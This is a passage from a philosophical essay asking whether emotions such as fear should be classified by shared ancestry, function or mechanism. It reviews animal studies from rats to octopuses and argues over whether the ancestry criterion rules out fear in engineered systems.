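Loaiza argues that the tests for homology are in effect functional criteria. If two traits can count as homologous because they play the same role in a larger system, someone who classifies emotions by ancestry is still identifying them by what they do. On this view, the ancestry approach is a version of functionalism with more emphasis on evolution.

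Loaiza's charge that ethologists use function to identify homologies fits some versions of the tests better than others. Clark's version of the position test mentions a trait's "functional role", but Ereshefsky's mentions only a behaviour's place in a larger pattern. Someone could record where a tail wag comes in a courtship sequence without knowing what it achieves. But Ereshefsky also lets behaviours pass the test of special quality for achieving the same distinctive function through different movements, so Loaiza is right about that test.

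Using function as evidence of homology doesn't make homology a functional relation. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but the rash isn't what makes the illness measles. Another disease could cause a similar rash, and a patient can have measles before the rash appears. Similarly, two states with the same role may have evolved separately, and two homologous states may now play different roles. A functionalist would have to group both pairs differently from someone who classifies by ancestry.

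Griffiths slightly complicates this reply. He thinks that if the tests ever conflicted with the Darwinian definition, biologists would keep using "homology" for whatever property the tests pick out. The tests would then help determine what homology is, as well as where it occurs. But that property need not be functional, because biologists use the same tests to exclude traits that merely do the same job.

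Neander objects that biologists sometimes infer a trait's function first and use it to decide what the trait is homologous to. Griffiths replies that this is true only if "function" means causal role. How a limb moves or what a brain region computes is an observable property, like the density of a bone, and biologists can compare such properties before they know why the trait evolved. If "function" means selected function, Griffiths thinks Neander's claim must be false, because selected function depends on homology.

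The distinction is useful, but Griffiths's conclusion about selected function is too strong. One fact can depend on another and still be easier to discover. Being a widow depends on having been married, for example, but someone who reads "widow" on a gravestone can infer the marriage. Likewise, a biologist might have good evidence that two traits were selected for the same unusual purpose, and treat this as a reason to suspect that they are homologous. Griffiths can still say that biologists don't always need such evidence. A biologist could investigate whether a kiwi's whiskers are modified feathers or something new by studying how they grow, without knowing what they are for.

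The distinction between causal role and selected function also explains the phrase "homology of function", which sounds contradictory because biologists normally contrast homology with similarity of function. Clark reports that the philosopher Alan Love and others have argued that the phrase makes sense if "function" means an activity or causal role, not what a trait evolved to do. The pecking movement of a courting bird can therefore be homologous, as an activity, to the movement its ancestors used to eat, although the two serve different purposes.

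### Identifying a trait before explaining it

Figdor (2024) argues in *Individuating Cognitive Characters* that biologists have to say what a trait is before they can ask whether species share it through homology or convergence. Figdor distinguishes a "character", a trait defined so that many species could have it, from a "phenotype", the form it takes in one species. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are very different phenotypes of the same character.

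Scientists once thought that only humans went through menopause, but later found it in killer whales and pilot whales. They could find it only because their definition of menopause did not require a human lifespan, and they could recognize it in whales before knowing whether humans and whales had inherited it from a common ancestor.

Figdor thinks psychologists often define a mental ability by its human form and then ask how closely other animals' abilities resemble it, a mistake these scientists avoided. Under such a definition, no other species can be more than a partial case. All three criteria for fear risk this mistake to some degree, because they take human fear as their reference point. To avoid it, researchers would need to compare fear in many species and decide which features of human fear belong to the general trait and which are peculiar to humans.

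Biologists can identify some traits without defining them by function. They identify a canine tooth partly by how it develops and where it sits in the jaw, regardless of what the animal does with it. But it is harder to see how they could identify fear without mentioning danger. So the first description of fear probably has to include its causal role, as it does when researchers look for its mechanism.

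### Homology at one level but not another

The first description also has to specify a level of organization. Ereshefsky discusses grasshopper songs that are homologous even though the insects produce them with different body parts.

Something like this may have happened to emotions. Clark discusses "encephalization", in which newer brain regions gradually take over or come to regulate the functions of older ones. An emotion could then be homologous in two species even though the brain regions most involved in it were not.

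Homologous genes, or networks of genes, can help to build structures that are not homologous. Biologists call this deep homology. For example, mammals and flies share the Pax6 gene, which starts the development of their eyes, but the eyes are not homologous. Fear in rats and octopuses might be related in this way.

Shared genes are the evidence of common ancestry that depends least on function, because researchers can compare gene sequences without knowing what the animals do when a predator appears. But they are also the weakest evidence that two animals have the same emotion. Mammal and fly eyes, for example, share a gene but are not homologous as eyes. To show that two fear responses are homologous as fear responses, researchers have to compare them as responses to danger, and that description includes their causal role.

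### Defining homology by development

So far, "homologous" has meant descended from the same ancestral trait. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu classify mental abilities using a developmental definition, which requires a shared process of development. They intend it to supplement the ancestral definition because they agree with Wagner that descent alone doesn't explain what keeps a trait the same.

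Krickel and Goddu also think earlier accounts of homologous mental abilities fail. The philosopher Claudia García applied the position test to systems that perform mental functions. But showing that two systems hold the same position requires showing that the larger systems containing them are the same. That requires comparing the positions of those larger systems in still larger ones, and so on. Vincent Bergeron avoided this regress by starting with homologous brain regions and asking what basic contribution each one makes. Bergeron suggested that the amygdala detects what is relevant to the animal. Krickel and Goddu object that this is too general to be useful, since many other parts of the brain do something similar.

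They prefer to start with what DiFrisco, Wagner and Love call "character identity mechanisms", the developmental mechanisms that determine which trait an organism develops rather than the form that trait takes. Many earlier processes can feed into such a mechanism, and many later ones can modify what it produces, but no other mechanism can replace it. For example, the gene *Ultrabithorax* is part of a mechanism that makes an insect's hindwing a hindwing. When researchers switch the gene off, a forewing grows where the hindwing would have been. Natural selection tends to preserve the mechanism because an organism without it would lack the trait.

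For mental abilities, Krickel and Goddu expect these mechanisms to include learning as well as the growth of the brain. Their main example is episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events along with where and when they happened. Humans can't remember their first few years, and there is evidence that monkeys and rodents have a similar gap. The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Justin Hayes proposed an explanation:

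1. Young animals of these species cannot move around by themselves, so their caregivers carry them.
2. Certain cells in and around the hippocampus represent places, but the animal has to move itself around for them to become tuned to its surroundings.
3. Until then, it can't form lasting memories of events in particular places.
4. Once it starts to move independently, the cells become tuned and episodic memory can develop.

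Krickel and Goddu would treat finding the same process in several species as a reason to think that those species share one kind of episodic memory, though they present the example only as a proof of concept. Moving around is probably not enough to produce episodic memory, and the same tuning is likely to be necessary for other abilities too. If so, finding that tuning in two species would not show which of those abilities they shared.

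This approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to observe a distant ancestor. It differs from classifying emotions by mechanism in the usual sense because it concerns how a fear circuit is built, not how the finished circuit works. But it still relies on function. Krickel and Goddu start with familiar abilities such as memory, which psychologists identify by what they do, and then look for the processes that produce them. They also accept that scientists distinguish mechanisms partly by their effects.

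If two lineages separately evolved the same way of developing fear, their fear would not be homologous under the ancestral definition, but it might be under the developmental one. This difference matters for engineered systems, which could share a kind of development with animals without sharing an ancestor. DiFrisco, Wagner and Love would probably resist calling such cases homologous, since they think that character identity mechanisms can themselves be traced as homologues through evolution.

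### Where ancestry and function still disagree

Research into a state's ancestry can therefore draw on its function. Biologists need some idea of the state's causal role to decide what to compare, and they can use that role as evidence of ancestry. They depend less on its selected function, which they can often leave until later. But ancestry and function still compete as accounts of what makes a state an instance of fear.

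Suppose a species of bird reaches an island with no predators. Over many generations, the males stop freezing at signs of danger and begin to freeze when they court females. The state that makes them freeze is homologous to fear in their ancestors, and much of its mechanism may be unchanged. A functionalist would say it is no longer fear, because danger doesn't cause it and it doesn't protect the bird. Someone who classifies strictly by ancestry should say it is the same trait with a new use, just as a penguin's flipper is a wing now used for swimming.

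It would be odd, though, to say that the courting male is afraid. A defender of the ancestry criterion could avoid this by requiring that the state still be a response to danger. A state would then need both the right ancestry and the right causal role to count as fear. The courting bird's state would not qualify, because it is no longer a response to danger. If an octopus evolved its response to danger separately, the ancestry condition would still exclude it, however closely that response resembled ours.

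## What animal studies show about ancestry, function and mechanism

The argument from causal depth predicts that findings about how rats respond to danger will usually hold for humans, but much less often for octopuses if they evolved their response separately. Experiments can test this prediction. Studies of rats and humans provide evidence about the toy model's *r*, the chance that two lineages have both kept an inherited mechanism, while studies of more distantly related animals provide evidence about *S*, the chance that separate lineages arrive at the same mechanism.

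### From rats to humans

Researchers worked out most of the threat circuit in rodents. According to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, amygdala damage in people weakens the learned skin response to a warning signal, but patients can still say that a shock followed the signal. Patients with a damaged hippocampus and an intact amygdala have trouble reporting this. So the rodent finding carried over to the body's learned response, but conscious knowledge of the threat seems to depend on other parts of the brain.

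Such patients are rare, and their brains may have reorganized since the damage. Brain imaging of healthy people has given mixed results. In *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat* (2021), the amygdala responded clearly to faces but not to signals that predicted a shock. A larger study, *Temporally and anatomically specific contributions of the human amygdala* (2022), found responses during threat learning, but only at certain times and in certain parts of the amygdala, which may be why some earlier studies missed them.

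Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026), in *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, tested the amygdala's role more directly by interfering with it. They aimed ultrasound through the skull at the amygdala of 25 healthy adults who were learning which pictures of snakes came before a mild shock. Each person saw two pairs of pictures, and in each pair one picture came before a shock half the time and the other never did. The researchers applied ultrasound with one pair and played only a matching sound with the other. They measured learning by the skin's response.

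The ultrasound slowed learning about the threatening snake over the first few trials, but people caught up by the end of training. When the researchers then turned off the ultrasound and showed the snakes without shocks, people stopped responding sooner to the snake they had learned about under ultrasound. In a second group of 25, ultrasound aimed at the hippocampus had neither effect, so the sound or sensation of the ultrasound probably does not explain the results. Meijer and colleagues point out that some animals with amygdala damage show the same pattern. With extra training, these animals can still learn about a threat, but they lose the response faster.

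Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, people who learn slowly can still catch up. If the learning rate α is 0.3, the expectation of a shock reaches 0.66 after three shocks and 0.97 after ten. If α is 0.15, it reaches 0.39 and then 0.80, and the gap keeps closing. These values are illustrative. Meijer and colleagues fitted the rule to their data and found slower learning with amygdala ultrasound than with hippocampus ultrasound. The study needs replication, partly because they had expected the largest effect late in training but found it early. They also did not record brain activity to confirm what the ultrasound did to the amygdala.

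Drug research has been less successful at extending findings from rodents to people. Corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) is a molecule that helps organize the response to stress. Drugs that block one of its receptors, CRF1, reduced anxiety and stress-driven drug seeking in animals. But *Pharmacotherapy of Anxiety Disorders* reports that one of these drugs, pexacerfont, did no better than a placebo in a randomized trial for generalized anxiety disorder. The dose was probably high enough, since it should have occupied nearly 90% of the receptors, according to *Corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) in brain aging* (2026). Another CRF1 blocker, verucerfont, failed in a laboratory test of human anxiety and in a trial with patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder, according to *Anti-stress neuropharmacological mechanisms and targets for addiction treatment*.

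These failures don't necessarily mean that humans and rodents have different mechanisms. *Corticotropin Releasing Hormone Signaling in the Bed Nuclei of the Stria Terminalis* points out that the drugs reached the patients' whole brains, while rodent experiments can target a single region. A patient with years of anxiety may also be in a different state from a rat that has just received a shock. Still, even when two states are homologous, a particular finding about one may not carry over to the other.

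### Anxious crayfish

The last common ancestor of mammals, crustaceans, insects and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago. *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin* (Fossat et al., 2014) provides the best-known evidence of an emotion-like state in a crustacean. Crayfish prefer the dark but normally explore lit places too. The researchers put them in an underwater maze shaped like a plus sign, with two dark arms and two lit ones. Over ten minutes, 55 unstressed crayfish spent an average of 43% of their time in the dark arms and 36% in the lit ones.

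The researchers stressed other crayfish with electric fields that repeatedly made them flick their tails, an escape movement. In the maze, these animals rarely entered the lit arms and often turned back at the entrance. After half an hour of stress, this avoidance lasted at least 30 minutes and disappeared within 90. The crayfish avoided the light in a new place without electric fields, so they were not just repeating a reflex or a response they had learned there.

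Stress also raised serotonin in the crayfish's brains, and unstressed crayfish injected with serotonin avoided the light too. Drugs that block serotonin prevented the avoidance when given before the stress. Chlordiazepoxide, a benzodiazepine that people take for anxiety, restored normal exploration in the stressed and the serotonin-injected crayfish. It had no significant effect on how unstressed crayfish moved or how long they spent in the light, which makes a general effect on activity less likely. It also did not prevent the rise in blood sugar that stress causes, so it seems to have acted on the avoidance rather than the whole stress response.

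*Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* (2017), from the same research group, reports similar avoidance in crayfish that had lost a fight. The strength of the avoidance depended mainly on how much the winner harassed the loser afterwards. Chlordiazepoxide again removed the avoidance, which the paper presents as confirmation "that it is homologous to human anxiety".

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Benzodiazepines act on receptors for GABA, a molecule that inhibits nerve cells in crustaceans as well as in mammals. If both lineages inherited these receptors from a common ancestor, the drug could reduce anxiety in both even if anxiety evolved separately in each.

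Studies of other crustaceans support the behavioural result better than the role of serotonin. In *Anxiety-like behaviour increases safety from fish predation in an amphipod crustacea* (2017), small shrimp-like animals spent more time in shelter the more shocks they had received. A drug that acts on receptors for a different molecule, glutamate, reversed this without making them less active. In *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness* (2016), Hamilton, Kwan and colleagues gave shore crabs fluoxetine (Prozac), which prolongs the action of serotonin. A high dose made the crabs less anxious, the opposite of what the crayfish results suggest.

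But *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin* (2024) found that serotonin increased anxiety-like behaviour in swimming crab larvae. The species, drugs and tests all differ, so these results don't strictly conflict. *The Role of 5-HT and DA Receptor Genes in Starvation-Induced Anxiety Behavior* (2026), another study of swimming crabs, also notes that researchers still have no clear criterion for identifying anxiety-like responses in crabs.

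### Flies under a shadow

In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (2015), Gibson and colleagues tested whether fruit flies have some of the emotion primitives that Anderson and Adolphs had proposed. They repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster, hopped and sometimes froze, and more shadows produced stronger and longer-lasting responses. Feeding flies left the food and took some time to return, and longer after more shadows, whereas a simple reflex would have ended when the shadow had passed.

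The researchers could model this behaviour with a "leaky integrator", an internal quantity that builds up with each shadow and then fades. The twenty-line robot's alarm variable works the same way. A single full-strength danger reading raises it from 0 to 0.1, and ten in a row raise it to about 0.65. If a fly followed this rule and returned to its food once the alarm fell below 0.05, it would wait seven steps after one shadow and 25 after ten. Flies and mammals could easily share a computation this simple without having inherited it from a common ancestor, so finding it in flies is weak evidence that their state is homologous to fear.

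Studying the nerve cells behind these responses reveals more about mechanism. *Serotonin distinctly controls behavioral states in restrained and freely moving Drosophila* found that when a fly cannot get free, serotonin cells in its nerve cord (which has some of the functions of a spinal cord) make it stay still through a receptor called 5-HT7.

Zebrafish also use this receptor in a defensive state. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an alarm substance from other zebrafish made the fish move less and react to weaker threats. Serotonin and its 5-HT7 receptors helped maintain this state, but the sustained activity that accompanied it was in the forebrain. Flies and fish therefore use the same receptor in different circuits, and a researcher who knew only the receptor would not know where in the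 nervous system to look.

### Pessimistic bees

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, looked for a similar bias in honeybees. They taught bees to extend their mouthparts for a mixture of two odours that came with sugar, and to withhold them from a second mixture that came with bitter quinine or weaker sugar. They then shook 78 of the bees for a minute, to simulate an attack on the hive, and left 69 alone. They tested each bee with both mixtures and three intermediate ones.

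The shaken bees were less likely to respond to the punished odour and to the new mixture closest to it. They responded to the rewarded odour as often as the other bees did, so shaking had not simply reduced their appetite or sense of smell. Bateson and colleagues concluded that the shaken bees expected punishment more. But the largest effect was on the punished odour, which was not ambiguous. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, that shaking might instead have made the bees more alert and better at telling the odours apart.

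In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) designed a better test. They taught bumblebees that one colour meant a large reward in one chamber and another colour meant a small reward in a different chamber. When a bee saw a colour in between, it had to choose a chamber, so reluctance to respond could not be mistaken for pessimism. Stressed bees were less likely to choose the chamber associated with the large reward. A study of fruit flies found a similar bias after shaking, but Baciadonna and colleagues note that it tested the flies in groups, so they may have influenced one another.

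Bees also show evidence of optimism, though it is more disputed. In one experiment, bumblebees that had just received an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution approached ambiguous colours faster, and a drug that blocks dopamine removed this effect. Strang and Muth proposed an explanation based on learning. Animals trained to avoid one colour often avoid similar colours too, and a surprise reward might narrow the range of colours they avoid. When Strang and Muth changed the training to make bees less likely to avoid similar colours, the difference between rewarded and unrewarded bees disappeared.

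Bateson and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to treat a pessimistic bias as proof of anxiety in dogs or rats but not in honeybees. They are right if we classify anxiety by function and the tests are equally good. But classifying by ancestry gives us a reason to treat the cases differently. If dogs and humans inherited anxiety from a common ancestor, a bias in dogs is a sign of a state we already expect them to have. For bees, we would first need evidence that they inherited the same state.

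The chemistry doesn't provide this evidence. Shaking lowered serotonin, dopamine and octopamine in the bees' blood, whereas stress raised serotonin in the brains of crayfish. Blood and brain levels need not change together, so the two results are hard to compare. The differences between insects are clearer. In honeybees and crickets, octopamine carries the signal for reward and dopamine the signal for punishment, while in fruit flies different groups of dopamine cells carry both. If these insects inherited their ability to learn about reward and punishment from a common ancestor, part of the mechanism has changed in at least one lineage.

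### Injured octopuses

The octopus experiments on pain also tested whether an octopus will avoid a place where it was hurt, which is close to learned fear. Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes this research, which Robyn Crook published in 2021. Crook first let pygmy octopuses explore a box with a striped chamber and a spotted one, and noted which each preferred. The next day, Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each of eight octopuses and kept each animal in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When they could choose again a few hours later, they avoided that chamber. Seven octopuses that had received only salt water kept their original preference.

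In a second test, Crook injected seven octopuses with acid and seven with salt water before keeping each in the chamber it preferred. Crook then gave them all lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and kept them in the other chamber. Only the acid group came to prefer that chamber, so lidocaine was not rewarding on its own. Crook concluded that the injured octopuses had valued the relief from pain.

However, Schnell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* that the experiment lacked an important control, as Sinmez and colleagues report. No group received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. The acid group might have chosen the second chamber only to avoid the first, where the pain had begun. The experiment is therefore good evidence that octopuses learn to avoid a place associated with injury, but weaker evidence that they learn to seek relief.

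Crook also found that nerves from an injured arm stayed active for more than 30 minutes, until lidocaine silenced them. Crook made these recordings after removing the central brain, so they show that the arm sends lasting signals but not what the brain does with them. According to *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018), octopuses without the part of the brain above the oesophagus could not learn to reject an object that came with a shock. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* (2022) extended some of Crook's results to cuttlefish, which groomed the site of an acid injection less when given lidocaine.

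None of these experiments compares how octopuses and rats process a threat from a predator. Griffiths's claim that their fear evolved separately is an inference from anatomy. It is plausible because their brains evolved separately and have very different structures, and an octopus does much of its processing in its arms. But nobody has mapped a fear circuit in the octopus.

### Shared molecules and shared emotions

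The table sets out what each animal seems to share with the mammals in these studies.

| Animal | Molecules | Circuit | Computation | Behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat and human | Many, though CRF1 drugs failed in people | Amygdala, for fast learning about threats | Similar learning from shocks | Learned response to a warning signal | Inheritance |
| Crayfish | Serotonin and GABA | No known counterpart of the amygdala | Unknown | Lasting avoidance of exposed places | Inherited molecules; origin of the whole state unclear |
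| Fruit fly | Serotonin | Different cells make the animal stay still | Perhaps a signal that builds up and fades | Graded, lasting defence | Inherited molecules; circuit probably separate |
| Honeybee | Serotonin and dopamine | No known counterpart of the amygdala | Perhaps a greater expectation of punishment | Caution after an attack | Inherited molecules; bias may be convergent |
| Octopus | Parts of nerve signalling that lidocaine blocks | Separately evolved brain | Learning to link a place with injury | Avoidance of that place | Probably convergence |

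The molecules match far better than the circuits, most likely because the molecules are very old. Sinmez and colleagues note that at least 30 systems of signalling peptides go back to the common ancestor of vertebrates, insects and molluscs. The channels that carry electrical signals in nerves are older than animals, so it is unsurprising that a local anaesthetic works on an octopus.

Besides its role in anxiety, serotonin affects feeding, daily rhythms and social behaviour in various animals. In crayfish it also slowed movement, and chlordiazepoxide removed the avoidance but did not reverse the slowing. An animal can respond to serotonin for several reasons, so a shared response to it is weak evidence about which states two animals share. Baciadonna and colleagues similarly argue that the role of these molecules in insects "does not imply emotional homology". They suggest that the molecules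 may have first helped to control movement and later took on a role in emotions.

Crayfish and humans may have inherited more than the molecules from their common ancestor. Fossat and colleagues think that a state like anxiety probably arose early in animal evolution. They note that crustaceans have a hormone centre that some biologists consider homologous to the one that helps control stress in vertebrates. Current evidence fits two possibilities. If the common ancestor already had a simple state of defensive alertness, crayfish and human anxiety might be homologous as defensive states, even if each lineage later evolved new circuits for them. If the ancestor had only the molecules and some of the cells, the case would be closer to deep homology, in which inherited parts help build structures that evolved separately.

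To decide between inheritance and convergence, researchers would need to study many more of the groups between crayfish and mammals on the evolutionary tree. If most of these animals had similar states with similar connections between cells, inheritance would be the better explanation. Scattered cases with different circuits would favour convergence. Finding more species that respond to benzodiazepines would not help much, because inherited GABA receptors could explain all of those responses.

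### How well ancestry predicts mechanism

The evidence for the argument from causal depth is strongest at the level of circuits. Studies of rats led researchers to the part of the human brain involved in fast threat learning, but they would have been little help in finding the cells that make a trapped fly stay still. This is the comparison that matters most to Griffiths.

Ancestry seems less useful for predicting computations. Researchers can describe some behaviour of flies, bees and octopuses with the same simple models they use for mammals, which suggests that *S* is high for these tasks. But a simple model can fit behaviour that a more complicated process produces, so the match could disappear once researchers examine the nerve cells.

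These experiments also don't test Griffiths's claim that homologous traits tend to keep similar mechanisms even when their functions change, because fear in rats and humans shares a function as well as an ancestor. They show at most that ancestry and function together are a better guide to circuits than function alone. To isolate the effect of ancestry, researchers would need homologous states that now have different functions, such as freezing in the imaginary island birds that use it in courtship.

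The choice of experiments may also make distant animals look more like mammals than they are, because researchers are more likely to find similarities when they test for them. Fossat and colleagues used a maze similar to one designed for rodents, and a drug already known to reduce anxiety in mammals. It would be fairer to choose in advance a list of findings about threat responses in rats, then check how many hold in humans and how many hold in crayfish or octopuses. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the CRF1 failures whether ancestry is a poor guide to drug effects or merely an imperfect one, because we don't know how often a drug that worked in octopuses would work in people.

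An animal with the function of fear but not its ancestry would respond to many kinds of danger with a state that grew with the threat, outlasted it and changed what the animal did next. The animal would learn which places and signals to avoid. Its closest relatives would lack the state or have only simpler parts of it, which would suggest that the state had evolved within the animal's own lineage. The circuit that produced the state would have no counterpart in the common ancestor the animal shared with mammals, although some of the circuit's molecules might.

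The octopus is the best candidate so far, but researchers have not shown that it meets this description. They would need to test its responses to predators as thoroughly as Gibson and colleagues tested flies' responses to shadows, and to study relatives such as the nautilus. Schnell and colleagues stress that gaps in the evidence for the less-studied groups reflect a lack of research and are not evidence that these animals lack the relevant abilities. We therefore can't yet say whether a state like fear arose within the octopus's branch of the molluscs or much earlier.

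## Whether engineered systems are excluded by the ancestry criterion

The octopus's case is open partly because octopuses and humans do have a common ancestor, which may have had a simple defensive state. A robot has no such ancestor. If ancestry decides what counts as fear, it seems we can rule out fear in machines without doing any experiments. The argument combines claims from Griffiths and Ereshefsky:

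1. Kinds of emotion, such as fear, are homologies. Each consists of states that are homologous to one another.
2. A state belongs to such a kind only if it descends from the same ancestral trait as the other members.
3. No state of an engineered system descends from a trait of an ancestral animal.
4. So no state of an engineered system is fear. At most, it is an analogue of fear.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds however good the engineering is. A robot might learn about danger and escape from it as well as any rat, and the state regulating that behaviour would still not be fear. The conclusion concerns only that state, so it leaves open whether the robot feels anything.

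### Historical essences

Artificial things can still be genuine under this argument. A laboratory can make real vitamin C, because only the structure matters. But Griffiths argues that ancestry unites a species. On this view, an animal on a distant planet that looked and behaved exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger.

In a 1999 chapter, Griffiths argued that natural kinds can have "historical essences". Philosophers have traditionally expected an essence to determine what belongs to a kind and to explain why its members are alike. Shared ancestry can do both for tigers, because tigers are alike largely through inheritance. If fear is more like tigers than like a chemical kind such as vitamin C, shared ancestry could be its essence too, in which case no laboratory could make fear from scratch.

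However, a kind can be historical without having a single origin. Khalidi, in *Etiological Kinds*, distinguishes kinds whose members share one particular origin from kinds whose members share a type of origin. Arabic, Hebrew and the other Semitic languages all come from one ancient language. Igneous rocks all formed when magma or lava cooled, but at many different times and places. The exclusion argument requires fear to be like the Semitic languages. If fear were more like igneous rock, and included any state that evolved because it helped an animal escape danger, the octopus could have fear even if its response evolved separately. A machine might qualify too, if its training counted as the right type of history.

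Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, identify kinds by the paths their members follow as they develop or evolve, rather than by adding historical essences to clusters of shared properties. Two states could perhaps follow the same kind of path from different starting points. So even if history matters to what fear is, we need a further reason to insist on one shared ancestor.

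### "Affect in name only"

Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, reaches a conclusion close to that of the exclusion argument by a different route, calling artificial affect "affect in name only". Moss's main example is Kismet, a social robot. Its designers, Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks, gave its states names such as disgust, fear and joy. They describe its disgust as a way for the robot to signal that it rejects an unwanted stimulus.

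Moss objects that human disgust evolved to stop people from eating toxic things and works through nausea and gagging, but Kismet has no digestive system. If Kismet's job were to pick up animal waste, disgust would make it withdraw, so its designers would need another state, which they call "interest", to override the disgust and make it approach. They could get the same result by leaving out the disgust. Moss concludes that the label "disgust" is arbitrary and misleading. Moss also argues that most human social emotions are tied to reproduction, through courtship, status and childrearing, and that a robot without genes or a biological body will not have the goals that go with them.

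These reasons to doubt that Kismet has disgust concern what disgust does and how the body produces it. They don't show that disgust requires a particular ancestor. An animal on another planet might have a digestive system, feel sick when it smells rotting food, and raise children. It would meet every condition Moss mentions, yet the ancestry criterion would exclude it. Moss's objections also weaken as engineers add what is missing. A robot that ran on organic fuel and could be damaged by contaminated fuel would have some use for disgust. Moss replies that even machines with artificial neurons and hormones would not court, mate or raise children, but this matters more for jealousy than for fear of a falling crate.

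Some of Moss's evidence is also out of date. Moss thought a machine without affect would struggle to decide whether someone can eat food that has fallen on the floor, because it would have too many considerations to work through. Language models now answer questions like this easily. This suggests that such judgements don't require human biology, though it doesn't show that the models have affect.

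### Which emotions does the argument cover?

The exclusion argument can't show that machines lack emotions in general, because Griffiths denies that emotions form a single kind. Griffiths compares "emotion" to "vitamin", a word for a varied group of chemicals that people need but their bodies mostly can't make. Griffiths thinks the best way to explain what a vitamin is is to describe the main kinds and how they differ. Similarly, we would have to ask of each emotion separately whether machines can have it.

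The first premise is most plausible for affect programs, such as sudden fear of a snake. Griffiths does not treat complex emotions as homologous to affect programs, so the argument might rule out sudden fear in a machine, but not guilt or months of worry about losing a job. A defender could reply that these emotions are narrower homologies, since Ereshefsky allows for psychological homologies that occur only within our species. If all humans inherited the capacity for guilt from the same early humans, a machine would still lack the right ancestor. Clark's view that some complex emotions, such as shame, are homologous to basic ones would extend the exclusion more directly.

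On Griffiths's account, worry about a job is only analogous to the fear that makes someone jump back from a snake, but it is still an emotion, and people still call it fear. So if a machine's state is "at most an analogue" of the affect program, that alone does not rule out its being fear in the ordinary sense. Someone who defends excluding machines has to deny that the worried employee is afraid, or explain why an analogue counts as fear in a person but not in a machine. One possible explanation is that people's worry often includes episodes of the affect program.

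The argument is weakest for emotions that people learn from their culture. Griffiths describes a third group, "socially sustained pretences", in which people follow a cultural model of how to behave. For example, someone who responds to losing a job with a killing spree may be out of control while still following a script taken from real and fictional cases. If such emotions exist, they come partly from stories, which a machine can also learn from.

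Some theories of particular emotions contradict the first premise. If Vaidya is right that anger essentially consists of a judgement, a machine that makes that judgement can be angry whatever its ancestry. But Griffiths could reply that the anger Vaidya describes is a complex emotion, distinct from affect-program anger, which can occur before any considered judgement.

### Ancestry as evidence and ancestry as definition

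The second premise requires descent from the ancestral trait. Whether we should accept it depends on why ancestry matters. On an evidential reading, we care about mechanism, and shared ancestry is a good sign that two states have the same one. On a constitutive reading, shared ancestry itself makes them the same kind of state.

The argument that ancestry excludes engineered systems works only if the right ancestry is part of what makes a state an emotion, just as descent is what makes someone your grandchild. No test of a stranger's character or appearance could make the stranger your grandchild. If ancestry is only evidence of emotion, in the way that a racehorse's pedigree is evidence that it will run fast, then other evidence can reduce the need for it, as when a buyer has already timed the horse.

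The argument from causal depth supports only the evidential reading, because it gives a reason to use ancestry as a guide to mechanism. Wiegman's *Angry Rats and Scaredy Cats* also presents Griffiths's claim as being about how reliably researchers can generalize from their findings. But evidence from ancestry matters less once researchers have examined the mechanism directly.

The toy model can show how quickly this happens. In its first case, the starting chance that two mechanisms match is 92% for homologous traits and 20% for separately evolved ones. Suppose the chance is only 1% for an engineered system, since its designers could have built it in many other ways. Suppose also that a test gives a positive result 95% of the time when two mechanisms match and 5% when they don't. Each positive result then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

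| System compared with human fear | Before testing | After one positive result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homologous trait | 92% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Separately evolved trait | 20% | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Engineered state | 1% | 16% | 78% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the tests are independent. In practice, several tests of one network might all miss the same difference. But on the evidential reading, ancestry gives us a reason to start out sceptical about a machine, and enough evidence about its mechanism can overcome that scepticism.

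A defender of the ancestry criterion could answer that inspection covers only the features someone has examined. Because homologues inherit so much from their common ancestor, a finding about almost any feature of one may hold for another. A machine that matched the rat's threat circuit might still differ in how its responses changed with age, illness or drugs. This is a good reason for caution in extending findings from animals to machines, but it gives ancestry only an evidential advantage. That advantage would also be smaller for a machine whose designers had copied an animal in more detail.

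Ereshefsky provides the clearest support for the constitutive reading. On this account, shared ancestry gives a psychological category its "identity conditions", which settle when two states are the same. Ereshefsky follows biologists who regard homology as sameness rather than similarity, so the tail wags of the two *Tilapia* species count as one behaviour although they look different. If sameness doesn't depend on similarity, a machine can't become a member of the category by resembling its members more closely.

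This supports the second premise, but only for categories that are homologies. Ereshefsky thinks that whether a given psychological category is a homology is an empirical question, to be settled case by case. Evidence that rat and human fear are homologous, meaning that they share an ancestor, would not show that we should use "fear" only for states with that ancestor. Biologists use the ancestral category "bird wing" alongside the broader functional category "wing". Someone who wants to exclude machines has to explain why "fear" should be an ancestral category like "bird wing" rather than a functional one like "wing".

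### A duplicate with no history

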